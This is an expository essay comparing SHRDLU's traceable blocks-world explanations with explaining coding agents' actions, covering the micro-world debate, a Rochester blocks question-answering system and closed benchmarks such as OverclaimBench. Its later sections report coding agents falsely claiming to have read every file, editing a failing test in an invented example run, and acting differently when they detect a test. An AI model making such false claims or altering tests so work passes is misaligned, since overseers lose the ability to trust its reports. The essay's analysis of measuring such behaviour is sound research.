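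A coding agent's log contains commands, file contents and results. Before software can use it to check a claim such as "I read every file", someone has to decide what counts as reading a file. Smyth and colleagues chose a lenient rule, which makes their verdicts more dependable but lets some exaggerated claims through. A language model can match a user's words to log entries much more flexibly than fixed rules can, but it may match them wrongly.

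SHRDLU moved a block because one procedure had called another, and its event memory recorded those calls. Engineers have no comparable way to recover the link between a language model's stored goals and its actions. The model may write "I will update the outdated test" before running the command that does so, but engineers can't tell from the stored sentence whether it influenced the command.

Minsky and Papert describe a similar gap in mathematics. A mathematician who needs the volume of an unusual shape may try to cut it into familiar ones. That strategy won't appear in the finished proof, even though it was crucial to finding the proof. A log can likewise contain every edit an agent made but not what led to them.

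SHRDLU's method still works for the parts of an agent that are ordinary code, such as a harness rule that blocks outgoing email.

### The argument over micro-worlds

Researchers disagreed early on about whether work on the blocks world would lead to anything larger. Minsky and Papert, who led this research at MIT, knew how artificial it was. They called a micro-world a "fairyland", about which almost every statement would be false in the real world. They defended such simplifications with the example of an engineer who analyzes a machine:

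1. The engineer assumes that all the parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction.
2. The equations then show infinite resistance at one frequency, which is impossible.
3. The engineer recognizes this as a sign that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency.
4. A second model, which includes damping, describes the machine's behavior near the resonance.

The simple model is false, but it helps identify what to investigate. Minsky and Papert planned to build many micro-worlds and eventually "knit them together". They also advised readers to be skeptical of SHRDLU's sample dialogue, because the program had a limited vocabulary and the person typing stayed within what it could handle.

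Wilks (1976), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, praised Winograd's SHRDLU as research but reported doubts about whether its methods would extend beyond the blocks world. One doubt was about logic, because conclusions in the blocks world follow with certainty, while everyday reasoning often relies on tendencies. If Winograd had added gravity, a block pushed off its support would have had to fall. But in "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", readers take "several" to mean the women because people who have been shot tend to fall, though they don't have to.

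Wilks also pointed out that SHRDLU defined "pick up" as a procedure for grasping an object and raising the hand, which does not help with a sentence about picking up one's bags and running for a train. The program could not handle "block" meaning an obstruction. Wilks found only one clearly ambiguous word in the system, "contain", which means one thing for a box and another for a stack.

But Wilks also said that nobody had shown SHRDLU's structures couldn't hold richer meanings. Even if they couldn't, he said, the program had combined knowledge of language with knowledge of a world, which earlier programs had barely done.

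The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more basic objection in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981) and again, with Stuart Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). In the later essay, they distinguish a set of related facts from a world, which also includes purposes, skills and practices. The worlds of business and theater make sense only to people who already share everyday human concerns. For example, a program could contain every rule for selling theater tickets and still have no basis for working out why the audience might want refunds when the star is ill. On this view, small worlds can't be combined to form the everyday one, because each of them depends on it.

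Winograd saw some of these limits early. The chapter with the sample dialogue also lists the program's shortcomings, including that it has almost no model of the person it is talking to. His example is "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." To tell what broke, a listener has to work out what the speaker wants. "It" is probably the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and probably the bottle if the speaker has asked for furniture polish.

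According to Wilks, Winograd soon stopped work on SHRDLU and began a new system on entirely different principles. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus reported that Winograd had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger's work in a computer science course. They quote him on "the difficulty of formalizing the commonsense background" that determines which goals matter in a situation. Winograd and Fernando Flores had developed this criticism in their 1986 book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*.

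Language models have since made much of the argument about language outdated. They usually have no trouble with the bags, the soldiers or the Coke bottle. They learned to handle such cases from enormous amounts of text, not by combining micro-worlds as Minsky and Papert had hoped.

Winograd had to write every one of SHRDLU's procedures by hand, which kept the program narrow but also allowed it to report the goal behind each movement. Training gives a language model far wider abilities, but it doesn't produce a list of goals that software could look up to explain the model's actions.

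Minsky and Papert's defense of simple models has held up better than their plan for combining those models. The blocks world shows which conditions a complete explanation needs. When one of those conditions doesn't hold for a coding agent, the developer learns what the record must supply or what the explanation must leave open.

### Real blocks and a memory of past scenes

Platonov, Kane and colleagues at the University of Rochester tested how well a program could answer spoken questions about real blocks (*A Spoken Dialogue System for Spatial Question Answering*, 2019). They put cubes with company logos on a table about 1.5 meters wide and tracked them with two Kinect sensors, which combine a camera with a depth sensor. Software built a three-dimensional model of the table and used it to answer questions such as "Which blocks are touching some red block?"

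Even with good coordinates, it may be unclear whether one block is "near" another. The system therefore gives each relation a value between 0 and 1. A nearness value of 0.55 would leave the answer in doubt, but the system raises the value if no other block is closer. Some disagreement with users is unavoidable because people also judge such relations differently from one another.

This version could answer questions only about the present, so it couldn't answer "What block did I just move?" Kane, Platonov and Schubert added a memory in *Registering Historical Context for Question Answering in a Blocks World Dialogue System*. The system records the center of each block and every move. To answer a question about an earlier moment, it starts from the present positions and works backward through the moves, much as MAX did. It can also correct a false assumption. If a person asks which block the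 Twitter block was on when it wasn't on any, the system says so.

Volunteers asked their own questions and marked the answers:

| | Questions about the present | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real table | Virtual copy |
| Volunteers | 5 | 4 |
| Questions scored | 329 | 387 |
| Correct | 219 (67%) | 297 (77%) |
| Partly correct | 45 (14%) | 13 (3%) |
| Incorrect | 65 (20%) | 77 (20%) |

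The 329 questions about the present exclude 59 that the speech recognizer garbled. In a separate count, Platonov and colleagues found that the software had misinterpreted 165 of 635 questions, and speech recognition caused just over half of these errors. For example, it turned "Starbucks block" into "Starbucks bloke". The software also didn't support some ordinary wordings, such as "by" for "near".

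The COVID-19 pandemic prevented tests of the memory on the real table, so volunteers typed their questions and moved virtual blocks, with no cameras or speech. Kane and colleagues argue that this should not affect the results, since the parts they wanted to evaluate were unchanged. That is reasonable for those parts, but the 77 percent accuracy was not measured on a system that watches real blocks. If speech recognition had spoiled about 15 percent of questions, as in the first study, accuracy would have fallen to roughly 65 percent. A camera could also miss a move while someone's arm was in the way, and every later answer that depended on that move could be wrong.

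About a third of the incorrect answers came from misread sentences. Many of the others came from questions that didn't specify a time period. "What blocks did I move before the Twitter block?" probably refers to recent moves, while "How many blocks did I move before the Twitter block?" probably refers to all of them. The software added "recently" to both questions.

An earlier version of the paper, *History-Aware Question Answering in a Blocks World Dialogue System* (Kane, Platonov and Schubert, 2020), reports a much lower result. It also used four volunteers and 496 questions, but counted only 250 of 472 answers as correct, or 53 percent. That count seems to include questions about the present, which the later one excludes. But excluding questions cannot raise the number of correct answers from 250 to 297, so the system, the marking or the data must have changed. The later version doesn't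 mention the difference, which makes its figure of 77 percent less certain.

The earlier version also describes a weakness in the memory, which stores each block as a center point with a box around it. As a result, the system may later treat two blocks as touching when there was a small gap between them. A person who had seen the gap might remember it.

Current language models would probably avoid most of the errors in speech and grammar, but they would still need an accurate record of the moves and might still have to ask which period the person meant.

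None of this tests explanations of actions. People moved the blocks, so the system had no goals of its own to report, and its memory contains no reasons. A follow-up by Platonov, Kane and Schubert (2021), *Generating Justifications in a Spatial Question-Answering Dialogue System for a Blocks World*, has the system justify its descriptions of the scene rather than its own actions.

### Test environments that close the world again

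Researchers who test current agents often recreate some of the blocks world's conditions on purpose. OverclaimBench gives the agent a fixed set of files. In Advani's customer-service tasks, code can compare the database's final state with the correct one. Because the researchers control what these environments contain, they can check whether many of an agent's claims are true.

Tests in closed toy worlds can show that an agent makes false claims even when nothing prevents an honest report. They also allow fair comparisons. When Smyth and colleagues compared runs with and without subagents, both groups had the same tasks and files, so the instruction to use subagents probably caused the better coverage. In real repositories, developers may use subagents mostly for large tasks, which would distort the comparison.

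A closed test can't show how often false claims occur in ordinary work, because that depends on the mix of tasks:

```
overall rate = sum over task types of (share of sessions × rate for that type)
```

Agents in OverclaimBench falsely claimed full coverage in 35.9 percent of all runs. If long file reviews made up 5 percent of a company's sessions and had the same rate of false claims, they would add 0.05 × 35.9 = 1.8 percentage points to the company's overall rate. The test doesn't cover the other 95 percent of sessions, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8 to 96.8 percent.

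Results may not even carry over from one closed test to another. Claude Fable 5 did well on Anthropic's test of honest summaries but often made false claims in OverclaimBench.

Some false claims can't occur in a closed environment. In real sessions, Yang, He and colleagues found a push to the wrong repository and a health check of an older version. A test with one repository and no live service would miss both errors. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and they don't always write that they have detected one.

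Even in a closed world, a check of the final state can miss bad work, such as the altered test in the invented run. A perfect check still would not show why the system made the edit, since several causes could produce the same files.

Testing one system in both simulated and real settings gives a more direct idea of how well results transfer. Liu and colleagues did this with REFLECT, whose explanations of robots' failures passed less often with a real robot arm than in simulation. The failures and the quality of the software's information also differed between the two settings, so the drop has more than one possible cause. The drop still suggests that developers should not expect a simulated score to hold in real use.

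A company that wants to know its own rate could sort a random sample of its sessions by type of task and check some reports from each type by hand. Closed tests would help it decide which types, such as long reviews, to sample most heavily. It could then use the rates from the hand checks in the formula.

### Two "why" questions

The difference between the two kinds of system is clearest when a person asks each of them about one action.

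| | "Why did you move the pyramid?" | "Why did you edit the test?" |
|---|---|---|
| What selected the action | Procedures that Winograd wrote | A language model's computation |
| What the record must contain | The event and its parent goal | The model's exact input, its version and settings, and all files as they were before the edit |
| What happens after the question | The program follows one link | A developer reruns the work many times with one thing changed |
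| Possible answer | "To get rid of it" | "The wording of the request made the edit much more likely" |

SHRDLU can answer at once because the link records the cause. The coding agent's harness can report that the edit followed a second test failure, but finding out what caused the edit takes an experiment.

Suppose the developer restores the files and runs the agent 50 times with the original request to repair "a failing test", then 50 times with a request to repair the handler. The agent edits the test in 20 of the first 50 runs (40 percent) and in 3 of the second 50 (6 percent). The difference is 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

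If these invented results were real, the agent would edit the test in about 40 of every 100 runs with the original wording. At most 6 of those edits would also have happened with the new wording, so at least 34 depended on the original wording. The developer could be fairly confident, but not certain, that the edit in question depended on it too.

The answer would also be incomplete. With the original wording, the agent left the test unchanged in 60 percent of runs, so the wording did not by itself determine what the agent did. Further experiments could change the contents of the test file or the result of the second test run. Each would need its own reruns, which would be possible only if the harness had saved enough to restart the work from the same point.

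SHRDLU could store the person's request as "because you asked me to" and discard the exact words, because its procedures had already turned them into a goal. But the coding agent's harness has to keep the exact words, since "a failing test" may be the phrase that led to the edit.
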